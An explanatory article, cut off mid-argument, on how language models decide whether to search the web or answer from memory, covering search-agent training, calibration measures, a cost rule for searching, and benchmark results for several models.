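# When language models should search the web or answer from memory, and how far to trust their confidence when they search

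## How does a model search the web, and what is calibrated confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts text well. In the process, the weights also come to store many facts. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Many models can also use a search engine. A search agent is a language model that can search the web, read the results and continue reasoning before it answers.

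A model that can search the web must decide, for every question, whether to search or answer from memory. Searching takes time and money, and can return worse information than the model already had. The model must also estimate how likely its answer is to be right, which the person asking usually cannot tell from the answer itself. The two judgements are connected, because a model that could detect when its memory is unreliable would also have a good reason to search in those cases.

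### From question to answer

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to use a search engine. One of their test questions shows the procedure well. It asks in which city and state the singer who endorsed Curious, a women's perfume, was born.

The model first writes that it needs to identify the singer. It then writes a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers. When a program outside the model detects the closing marker, it pauses the writing, sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the text. The model continues with those passages as part of its input. One of them names Britney Spears, so the model writes a second query about her birthplace and receives a biography that says she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It runs a third search, on the location of McComb, and then answers correctly. Jin and colleagues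 interpret the third search as the model verifying its conclusion, but one could equally call it unnecessary, since the biography had already given the city and state. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches the researchers' limit of four actions.

The search engine in this experiment covered a copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and returned passages directly. On the live web, a search engine usually returns a list of titles with short extracts, called snippets, and the agent has to open a page to read the rest. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a model text commands to run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page and quote an extract. Once browsing ended, the model received only the question and its saved quotations, and wrote its answer from those.

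A model that answers from parametric knowledge skips all of this. Jin and colleagues put the perfume question to a model that had gone through similar training without a search engine. It wrote that the singer was Beyoncé, born in Houston, and answered "Houston". Beyoncé was born in Houston, but she is the wrong singer. The model guessed her link to the perfume, and the guess looks exactly like a recollection.

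### What each route gets wrong

Parametric knowledge ends with the training text, so it misses later events and becomes outdated as facts change. It is also limited on specialist and obscure topics. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaSearch* that models may invent answers to questions beyond their knowledge boundary, the line between questions a model can answer from parametric knowledge and those it cannot. This boundary differs between models. Jin and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 from memory on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model with 3 billion weights matched the expected answer 29% of the time, the one with 7 billion 41%, and the one with 14 billion 53%.

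Searching can help a model answer more factual questions correctly. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running one 3-billion-weight model on Natural Questions, a standard collection of factual questions. The model got 15.5% right from memory, 34.3% when a prompt told it that it could search, and 43.1% after training in how to search. On HotpotQA, where an answer typically depends on facts from two different pages, accuracy rose less, from 18.7% to 22.4% and 27.4%.

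Search can also fail, either because the right page doesn't come up or because it comes up among pages that are irrelevant, outdated or false. Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages retrieved per query while training their 7-billion-weight model. Three passages worked best, with an average accuracy of 43.1% over seven question sets, compared with 37.5% for one passage and 40.0% for five. They suspect that a single passage too often misses the needed fact, and that five bring in enough noise to teach the model to ignore what it retrieves.

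One of their failed cases is more troubling than a missed page, because the agent searched for its own guess and treated the result as support. The question was who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the series *Bonanza*. The agent correctly identified the actor as Ray Teal, then searched twice for a film with both men and found none. It then added "directed by Sam Peckinpah" to the query, although his name hadn't appeared in any of the displayed results. The search returned a passage about Peckinpah that mentioned neither actor, and the agent answered "Sam Peckinpah". The expected answer was Louis King.

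Search may replace a better answer from memory with a worse one. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) contains 289 hard questions about material on the Chinese web. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% correctly from memory and only 7.6% with web search enabled. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode more accurate internal knowledge. However, the search figure comes from DeepSeek's consumer product, which performed a single round of retrieval, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model could search.

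Searching also has drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. Lin and colleagues list delay, expense, exposure to malicious pages, and the risk that a query leaks private information.

### How models learned to search

At first, the model did not decide when to search. In retrieval-augmented generation, introduced in 2020, the system always searched once, using the user's question as the query, then gave the model the passages and had it answer. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI taught versions of GPT-3 to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. When this second model picked the best of 64 drafts, people preferred the chosen answer to the human demonstrators' own 56% of the time. *ReAct* (2022) showed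 that prompting alone, with a few written examples, could get a model to alternate between reasoning and actions. Search-R1, in March 2025, returned to training but replaced human demonstrations with a signal that is much easier to obtain, the correctness of the final answer. *ReSearch*, from the same month, took the same approach and also used no human-written reasoning steps.

This kind of training is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a question and can search any number of times up to the limit. A program compares the final answer with a known correct one and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then changes the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more probable. Useful queries become more common because they tend to occur in attempts that end in a correct answer, even though nobody labels individual queries as good or bad.

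A reward of 1 means little without some idea of what to expect. On an easy question it is routine, and on a hard one it is a rare success from which the model should learn a lot. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples several answers to the same question and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each answer then receives an "advantage":

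advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the perfume question and answers Houston, McComb, New Orleans and Nashville. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The McComb attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. (Some implementations use another common convention for the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.) Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the McComb attempt, including its search queries, and lowers the probability of the tokens it wrote in the other three. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model keep the changes small.

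If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) tries to fix this. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups in which most attempts have the same result. A correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 when it is the only one in four, but +1 when two of the four are correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

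When a model trains with search, part of the text in each attempt comes from the search engine. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the update, so that the model learns only from tokens it wrote itself. Their 7-billion-weight model averaged 43.1% with this exclusion and 34.3% without it. The fixed retrieve-then-answer pipeline reached 30.4%, and the same kind of training without a search engine reached 27.6%. These results come from PPO, the default in Search-R1. GRPO, with five attempts per question, learned faster but sometimes collapsed in long runs.

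An outcome reward is only as accurate as the comparison between the agent's answer and the answer key. Search-R1 rewards an answer only if the two match exactly after the text is tidied up. In one case, the question was the title of the rock band Weezer's first album. The agent found a page describing the album as self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer" and received no reward because the answer key had "The Blue Album". Every measure of correctness below includes errors of this kind.

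The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how many times the model searched or how certain it sounded. Lin and colleagues later found that a trained Search-R1 model searched on every question. The training also gives the model no reason to report its doubts.

### Stated confidence and how to score it

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for the probability that the answer is right. The probability it states is called verbalized confidence. Xuan and colleagues had their agents write a number from 0 to 100 with each answer. Zhou and colleagues asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence percentage. Their grading prompt, which they took from an earlier English benchmark, records 100% whenever a response gives no confidence, which can only raise the measured confidence.

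Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Measuring this takes a batch of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. In the following invented batch of ten, six answers are right.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
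|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 |

We check calibration by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. At 0.9 confidence, three of four answers are right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. At 0.8, accuracy is two in three and the gap is 0.13. At 0.6, accuracy is one in two and the gap is 0.10. At 0.3, the only answer is wrong, so the gap is 0.30. The model is overconfident at every level.

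Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses these gaps into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the table, this gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 ≈ 0.15, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

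ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Xuan and colleagues, and the more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) divide the confidence scale into ten equal bands, while Zhou and colleagues use five. Wider bands can hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same band cancel out. All the gaps in the table are in the same direction, so five bands also give 0.15. A band with very few answers can show a large gap even when the model's confidence is well calibrated. The single answer at 0.3, for example, had to produce a gap of 0.3 if it was wrong or 0.7 if it was right.

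The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It does not require grouping the answers. The last column of the table adds up to 2.17, so the Brier score is 0.217. Lower is better, and a model that always said 0.5 would score exactly 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Squaring gives large differences more weight, and answers 4 and 7 account for two thirds of the total. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability.

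AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 14 pairs and ties in 6, AUROC is (14 + 3) ÷ 24, or 0.71. Chance gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it at 0.71.

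The false-certain rate is the share of all answers that are wrong yet stated with high confidence. It depends on the threshold for "high". If that means 0.8 or more, answers 4 and 7 qualify and the rate is 0.20; at a threshold of 0.9 it falls to 0.10. Of the measures here, it comes closest to measuring the harm a user might suffer by acting on a confident wrong answer.

The measures can disagree sharply. The next table compares the ten answers with three other invented models, each of which always states the same confidence. The threshold for false certainty is 0.8.

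| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | False-certain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers above | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.217 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Six of ten right, always says 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Six of ten right, always says 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Nine of ten right, always says 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The model that gets nine of ten right is the most accurate, but it is badly calibrated because its confidence is 40 points below its accuracy. The model whose confidence is always 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and ranks first on ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check or which questions to search for, because it is the same for all of them. The overconfident model from the first table has a better Brier score, and its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

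Real systems can also be well calibrated and still get most answers wrong. On BrowseComp-ZH, OpenAI's Deep Research answered 42.9% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 9%, so its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy. OpenAI's o1, working without a browser, answered 29.1% correctly with a calibration error of 52%.

### A ceiling on overconfidence

Accuracy and ECE are not independent, and this matters for comparing a model's calibration with and without search. Take a model that is only ever overconfident: in every group, average confidence is at least as high as accuracy. The absolute value in the ECE formula then has no effect, because each gap is just confidence minus accuracy. Weighted by group size, the group confidences add up to the average confidence over all answers, and the group accuracies add up to the overall accuracy. So

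ECE = average confidence − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

since confidence cannot exceed 1. The ten answers illustrate it. Their average confidence is 0.75 and their accuracy 0.60, which gives 0.15 again, well below the ceiling of 0.40.

A model reaches the ceiling only if it claims complete certainty every time, and ordinary outcome training can produce a model that comes very close to doing so. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on HotpotQA questions, rewarding only correctness. The questions came with eight paragraphs of text, from which the researchers had sometimes removed the relevant ones. The trained model was right 63.0% of the time, so its ceiling was 0.37. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. The Brier score must equal the error rate when every wrong answer contributes 1 and every right answer 0.

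The ceiling falls as accuracy rises. If a model always reports 100% confidence and search raises its accuracy from 30% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.70 to 0.20 although its stated confidence has not changed. A lower ECE after search or training is therefore weak evidence of more honest confidence, unless the drop is larger than the gain in accuracy would produce by itself. An ECE above 1 − accuracy means that the model is underconfident somewhere, as with the invented model that was right nine times in ten and had an ECE of 0.40.

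## When is a web search worth making?

A search is worth making when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the time and resources the search uses. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0 and searching subtracts 0.1. If the model would be right 85% of the time after searching, searching is worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 on average. Answering from memory is worth the model's accuracy without a search, so the model should search only if that accuracy is below 75%. At 80%, a search would still make the answer more likely to be right, but the improvement is worth only 0.05, less than the 0.1 that searching subtracts.

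If V is the value of a right answer and c is the cost of a search, the rule is:

search if (accuracy with search − accuracy from memory) × V > c

The accuracy below which a model should search rises with the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 10 and a search still costs 0.1, the gain in accuracy has to exceed only one percentage point, so the model should search whenever its unaided accuracy is below 84%. If a right answer is worth only 0.2, the gain has to exceed 50 points, and the threshold drops to 35%.

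Wrong answers can also do harm. If a wrong answer does harm L, turning it into a right one gains V + L, which replaces V in the rule. With V = 1 and L = 4, a search has to add only two points of accuracy, and the threshold rises to 83%. The potential harm also makes abstaining more attractive. Abstaining is worth 0, while answering is worth more than 0 only when accuracy exceeds L ÷ (V + L), here 80%. A model with 60% unaided accuracy would lose 1 on average by answering from memory but gain 0.85 × 5 − 4 − 0.1 = 0.15 by searching first, so it should search. If searching subtracted 0.3 instead of 0.1, it should abstain.

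A fixed confidence threshold, such as "search below 75%", is therefore right for only one combination of search burden and stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that can ask the user a question, weighing the expected gain from each question against the burden on the user. A penalty for searching can also reverse the ranking of two policies. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), always searching raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but earned slightly less reward than never searching when searching steeply discounted the reward.

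### What a search costs

The cost in money is the easiest to measure. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 400 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Letting it search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%, and average token use per question from 1,069 to 6,829. At $1 per million tokens, the price in their worked example, the extra tokens cost about half a cent per question. Only about one question in 24 yields an additional right answer, so each additional right answer costs about 14 cents. At that price, searching every time is worth the money only if a right answer is worth more than about 14 cents.

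Delay, lost privacy and exposure to malicious pages are harder to quantify. Delay matters more in a conversation than in a report that runs overnight. A query about symptoms discloses more to the search provider than one about a film director, whether or not the results help. A malicious page may contain instructions planted to manipulate the model. None of the experiments in this section accounts for privacy or malicious pages, so they all make searching look somewhat more worthwhile than it is.

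A search can also overturn a correct answer. The rule already accounts for this through accuracy with search, but it means that even a free search can be a mistake. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion weights answer questions from memory and then from five retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, retrieval corrected 31.9% of all answers and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar question set, it corrected 15.9% and turned 8.8% from right to wrong. The model had answered only 21.3% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly from memory, so retrieval overturned about four in ten of its correct answers. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, which probably made this worse. In a manual check of 60 apparent cases of harm, annotators confirmed 52. Most of these were faulty comparisons or mix-ups between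 entities, and the annotators usually attributed the error to how the model used the passages rather than to the passages themselves.

Deciding whether to search also uses tokens. Ning and colleagues had a model answer twice from memory and search only if the answers disagreed. Even counting the tokens for both trial answers, this saved 1,241 tokens per question compared with always searching. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, that saving would offset a 0.6-point drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points.

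### Need, utility and affordability

To apply the rule, a model has to estimate its accuracy on the question both from memory and with search. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate the decision into need, utility and affordability. Need is whether the model falls short without the tool, utility is how much the tool changes the score, and affordability is whether that change justifies the cost. The researchers obtain a true version of each by running the model with and without the tool, and infer a perceived version from the model's statements and choices.

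| | True version | Perceived version |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The score without the tool is below an acceptable level | Asked whether it knows the answer or needs help, the model indicates that it needs help |
| Utility | The score with the tool minus the score without it | The model calls the tool when free to choose |
| Affordability | With a budget of K calls, the K questions with the largest gains | The first K questions on which the model calls the tool |

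A search call is only indirect evidence of perceived utility, because a model trained to search every time will call the tool regardless of how useful it predicts the results will be.

A search can help less when the model already answers well from memory. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a search can add at most 1 minus the score from memory. An answer that scores 0.9 from memory can gain at most 0.1 from a search, but can lose up to 0.9.

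Need does not guarantee utility, however. Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, to square numbers of up to 40 digits. It got all 1,000 wrong from memory, and a calculator didn't help with any of them because the model couldn't use it properly. Utility is also harder to predict than need, because it depends not only on the model and the question but also on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it.

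### Seven models with and without search

Wu and colleagues tested six open models, with 3 billion to 120 billion weights, and the April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three tasks used a calculator: word problems with large numbers, chains of multiplications, and the squares. The other three used web search and consisted of 500 requests to describe an entity (a person, place or thing) mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations, 500 questions from real users, and 314 short factual questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The search tool returned up to five titles with snippets, but not the full pages.

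For the entity task, GPT-4o split each description into separate claims and checked each claim on the web. The score is the share of claims it judged correct. The hindsight optimum in the table comes from searching only where the answer with search scored higher. Percentages in brackets show how often the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Hindsight optimum |
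|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

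No model did better by deciding for itself when to search than by always searching. But always searching uses far more searches, so it is fairer to compare a model's own choices with the same number of searches on randomly chosen entities. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching on a random 30% of entities would give about 0.61 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.655. Its own choices gave 0.72, so it was clearly picking entities on which search helped. GPT-5.5 got 0.85 with its own choices, about the same as it would get from random searches.

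The cost rule also changes the ranking. At a cost of 0.1 per search, GPT-OSS-120B nets 0.69 by deciding for itself when to search, 0.66 by always searching and 0.61 by never searching. Always searching is best only when the cost is below about 0.06. For GPT-5.5, search adds so little on this task that never searching is best at any cost above 0.01.

The averages don't show how often search left an entity's score about the same. Wu and colleagues grouped the scores of GPT-OSS-120B into a low band (up to 0.1), a high band (0.9 and above) and a wide middle band. Forcing the model to search left 58% of the 500 entities in the same band, moved 31% to a higher one and moved 11% to a lower one. Nearly all of the drops were among the 150 entities that scored in the high band without search, 48 of which fell to a lower band.

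"Sky Blue" was one of those. GPT-OSS-120B described the color from memory and scored 1. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. Given these, the model wrote about the club, added details not in the displayed results, and scored 0.58.

Each answer to a BFCL question is either right or wrong, so the shares of answers that search helped or harmed can be calculated from the scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without search, 0.57 with it, and 0.76 when the better option was chosen in hindsight for each question. Search therefore corrected 11% of its answers, turned 19% from right to wrong, and made no difference to the other 70%. For GPT-OSS-120B, which knew far fewer of the answers, search corrected 41% and turned 3% from right to wrong. Wu and colleagues capped every response at 512 tokens, which they acknowledge may understate the value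 of tools for models that reason at length.

On the real users' questions, always searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45, while letting it decide when to search raised the score to 0.57. The choice of search engine mattered less. On the entity task, the same model scored between 0.75 and 0.78 when it always searched, whether it used Google, Brave, Tavily or Perplexity.

The models often misjudged whether a search would help. With Perplexity's engine, search improved 173 entity descriptions, but GPT-OSS-120B chose to search for only 79 of them. It also searched for 65 of the 327 that search didn't improve. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after indicating that it needed no help.

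The entity scores have two weaknesses. First, humans have checked GPT-4o's verdicts only to a limited extent. Three annotators reviewed 100 responses and endorsed between 92% and 99.9% of the verdicts, but they disagreed so rarely that Wu and colleagues do not treat this as proof of reliability. Second, a refusal contains no claims and scores 0, the same as a description in which every claim is false, so the scores would miss any harm search does by making a model less likely to abstain.

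### Predicting need and utility under a budget

Wu and colleagues also told the models how much each search cost and how many searches they had left. Most searched less as the cost rose, but they regularly overspent. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none kept its searching under control.

As an alternative, the researchers trained small classifiers on each open model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. One classifier predicted true need, and another predicted utility, meaning whether the tool would improve the score. The researchers trained both on questions whose outcomes they already had and tested them on the rest. For GPT-OSS-120B on the entity task, the need classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and the utility classifier 0.69. Across the six models, AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 for need and from 0.56 to 0.69 for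 utility.

The researchers tested the estimators with a limited number of searches, giving them to the questions with the highest predicted need. With enough searches for 40% of the entities, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 0.78 this way, compared with 0.74 when the model chose when to search, and Gemma scored 0.71 compared with 0.67. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 either way. With enough searches for only 20%, it did slightly better when it chose for itself, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.66. On the real users' questions, it also did better choosing for itself at the 40% limit, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.53.

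The comparison favors the estimator because it ranks the whole batch of questions before any search, whereas the model's own calls count in the order they come until the search budget runs out. Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Gemma search for over 90% of entities when free to choose, so their first calls are close to a random sample. Searching for a random 40% would give them about 0.74 and 0.68, almost exactly their actual scores. For these two models, the result shows that the estimator beats chance, which is useful but less impressive than beating deliberate choices about when to search.

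The utility estimator predicts the quantity that the decision depends on, yet it helped less. Without a budget, GPT-OSS-120B using the estimator scored 0.74 on the entity task while searching for 58% of entities, compared with 0.76 when it always searched. Under a budget, the estimator's gains over the models' own choices were uneven, and it stayed well below the optimum. Adding a description of the search tool to its input did not reliably help, since a description doesn't show what a particular search will return.

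### How much of the hindsight optimum is luck?

For GPT-5.5, the hindsight optimum is 8 points above always searching, but better decisions could close only part of that gap. Wu and colleagues note that the optimum is calculated by choosing between searching and answering from memory after both outcomes are known. When the outcomes vary by chance, it therefore includes gains from luck that nobody could predict.

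Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whether it searches or not. No policy can score above 0.5, because the choice makes no difference. But if the model answers once each way, independently, at least one answer is right 75% of the time, so the hindsight optimum scores 0.75.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works this out for the choice between several models, and the mathematics also fits the choice between memory and search. The gap splits into two parts:

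optimum − policy = (best choice in advance − policy) + (optimum − best choice in advance)

Better decisions about when to search can raise a policy's accuracy only to that of the best choice in advance. The remaining gap to the hindsight optimum, which counts a question as correct if either run succeeds, is due to luck. When the two runs are independent, this gap equals the chance that the better option fails times the chance that the other succeeds. If a model is right 80% of the time with search and 60% from memory, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the hindsight optimum is 0.92, although no policy can exceed 0.80. If the runs are not independent, the optimum can be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.

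The same effect could produce much of GPT-5.5's gap on the entity task. If search made no difference to a model, and each of its descriptions contained ten claims with an independent 85% chance of passing the check, choosing the better of two descriptions would give an average score of 0.91. The one written with search would win outright 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's actual figures were 0.94 and 39%. This doesn't prove that its gap is mostly luck, since real claims are not independent and descriptions vary in length, but a comparison of single answers can't rule that out. The problem is probably smaller for the open models, because they ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from word choice, while GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1. Errors by the judge can still inflate the optimum for all of them.

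Chance variation of this kind is common. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) gave a DeepSeek model the same questions and passages twice, and 10.9% of the answer pairs differed in meaning. One remedy is to pick the best option using one set of runs and score it on another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for a different choice, how many attempts a model should make at each science problem, and the score of the option that had looked best fell by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for another.

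Ning and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model four times with search and four times without on each of 1,632 questions. After removing the run-to-run noise, they found that the gain from searching averaged 5.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points between questions. A policy that knew how much search would help on each question could use these differences to decide when to search. But the predictors they trained on past results explained less than 2% of the variation.

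They then used two runs of each kind to decide whether to search on a question, and scored the decision on the other two. When tokens were free, this method was 0.36 points less accurate than always searching, well within the margin of error. With tokens at the reference price, it was worth 2.49 points more than the best fixed policy, mainly because it skipped searches that added little. Two runs give only a rough estimate of how much searching helps on a question, so better information could still improve accuracy. But a real agent would have to pay for trial runs or decide without them.

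## How well do current models judge when to search?

Current models usually search when a question is clearly about something recent, but they also search for many facts they could have recalled. The cost of a search and how much it is likely to improve the answer have only a small effect on whether they search. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2024 and early 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

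### What the providers document

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the decision to the model by default. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, such as news, prices, and details about people or organizations. It answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts, mathematics or coding concepts. Developers can cap the number of searches, and they can make Claude search more or less readily through the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more.

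OpenAI's *Web search* says the model chooses whether to search based on the prompt, except in an older interface whose search models always search first. OpenAI's general guide to tools adds that a model will typically search when a prompt asks for information from after its training cutoff, and that developers can override the model's choice.

These policies sort questions mainly by topic and date, whereas the cost rule depends on how much a search would improve a particular model's answer. The two can disagree because a long-established fact may still be too obscure for the model to know. A model may also search for a fact it probably knows. In Anthropic's sample response, Claude searches for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, although the sample mainly illustrates the format.

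### Stable facts and changed facts

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested how four models use their providers' built-in search. The latest version reports experiments from August 2026. These used 783 questions about facts as of a specific date before the models' training ended, such as who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. Another 288 ask about the present and have answers that changed after training. The models could search at most twice per question, and the prompt did not encourage them to search.

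| Model | Stable facts: accuracy from memory | Stable facts: accuracy with search available | Stable facts: how often it searched | Changed facts: accuracy | Changed facts: how often it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 78% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 87% | 60.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 84% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 77% | 66.2% | 93.9% |

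The models searched for stable facts only 4 to 17 percentage points less often than for changed facts, based on Kale's outcome tables, which list how each searched question turned out with and without search. Many of the searches for stable facts were reasonable, since the models did not know all of these facts. But each model had correctly answered from memory between 36% and 40% of the questions on which it searched.

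On questions about facts that had changed, the models skipped a needed search 6% to 12.5% of the time, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. Skipped searches explain only part of their errors. Kale also built a simple pipeline that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. With it, GPT-5 answered 90.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 71.4% using OpenAI's search. GPT-5 had skipped the search on 7.9% of the questions, and getting all of those right would have raised its score with OpenAI's search to only 79.3%. Most of the gap must come from what happened after the model decided to search.

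Two annotators sorted samples of failed searches by the earliest step that explained the failure. On stable facts, poor queries caused 50% to 60% of the failures, poor sources 23% to 40%, and misuse of good sources 11% to 17%. For the Open Knowledge Foundation question, one model searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. On changed facts, poor sources caused about as many failures as poor queries.

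Accuracy was lower when the models searched more. On stable facts, GPT-5 was right 92.4% of the time when it didn't search, 85.2% after one search and 71.2% after two. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 78.6%, 77.7% and 35.1%. These groups contain different questions, so the drop need not mean, as Kale suggests, that unnecessary searches can do harm. A model tends to skip the search when it knows the answer and to search again when the first search finds nothing useful, so the hardest questions end up in the last group. On the 655 stable questions where GPT-5 searched, comparing its answers with and without search shows that searching corrected 309 and turned 22 from right to wrong. Measuring the effect of a second search would require running the same questions with a limit of one search and a limit of two.

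Kale reports that, at $10 per thousand searches, search fees per corrected answer on stable facts are 2.2 to 3.4 cents, with both Claude models cheaper than both GPT models. Dividing total fees by the corrections in the outcome tables gives 2.5 to 3.4 cents. By that calculation GPT-5, at 2.6 cents, is cheaper than Sonnet 4.6, at 3.0, so the Claude advantage is not reliable. Neither calculation includes the cost of the tokens the model reads. Anthropic's sample response lists 6,039 input tokens after a single search.

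### Checking the accuracy and confidence figures

Some of Kale's figures contradict each other. According to the outcome tables, GPT-5 searched on 655 questions and answered 237 of those correctly from memory. Even if it also answered the other 128 questions correctly, its accuracy from memory would be 365 out of 783, or 46.6%, far below the stated 75.5%. For Sonnet 4.6, the maximum is 52.5%, but the stated figure is 73.1%.

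The stated accuracies with search are also too high for every model except Haiku 4.5. GPT-5's stated accuracy is 90.7%, but combining the outcome tables with its accuracy on unsearched questions gives about 82%. Search improved GPT-5's accuracy by 15 points under one set of figures and 37 under the other. Kale also describes 150 failed searches per model on stable facts, but the outcome tables contain only 131 for GPT-5.

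The confidence results have a more serious problem. Kale reports that calibration worsened with search because all four models became systematically overconfident. As explained earlier, the ECE of a purely overconfident model cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. Its Brier score has the same limit, because it rises as confidence moves further above accuracy and equals the error rate at 100% confidence.

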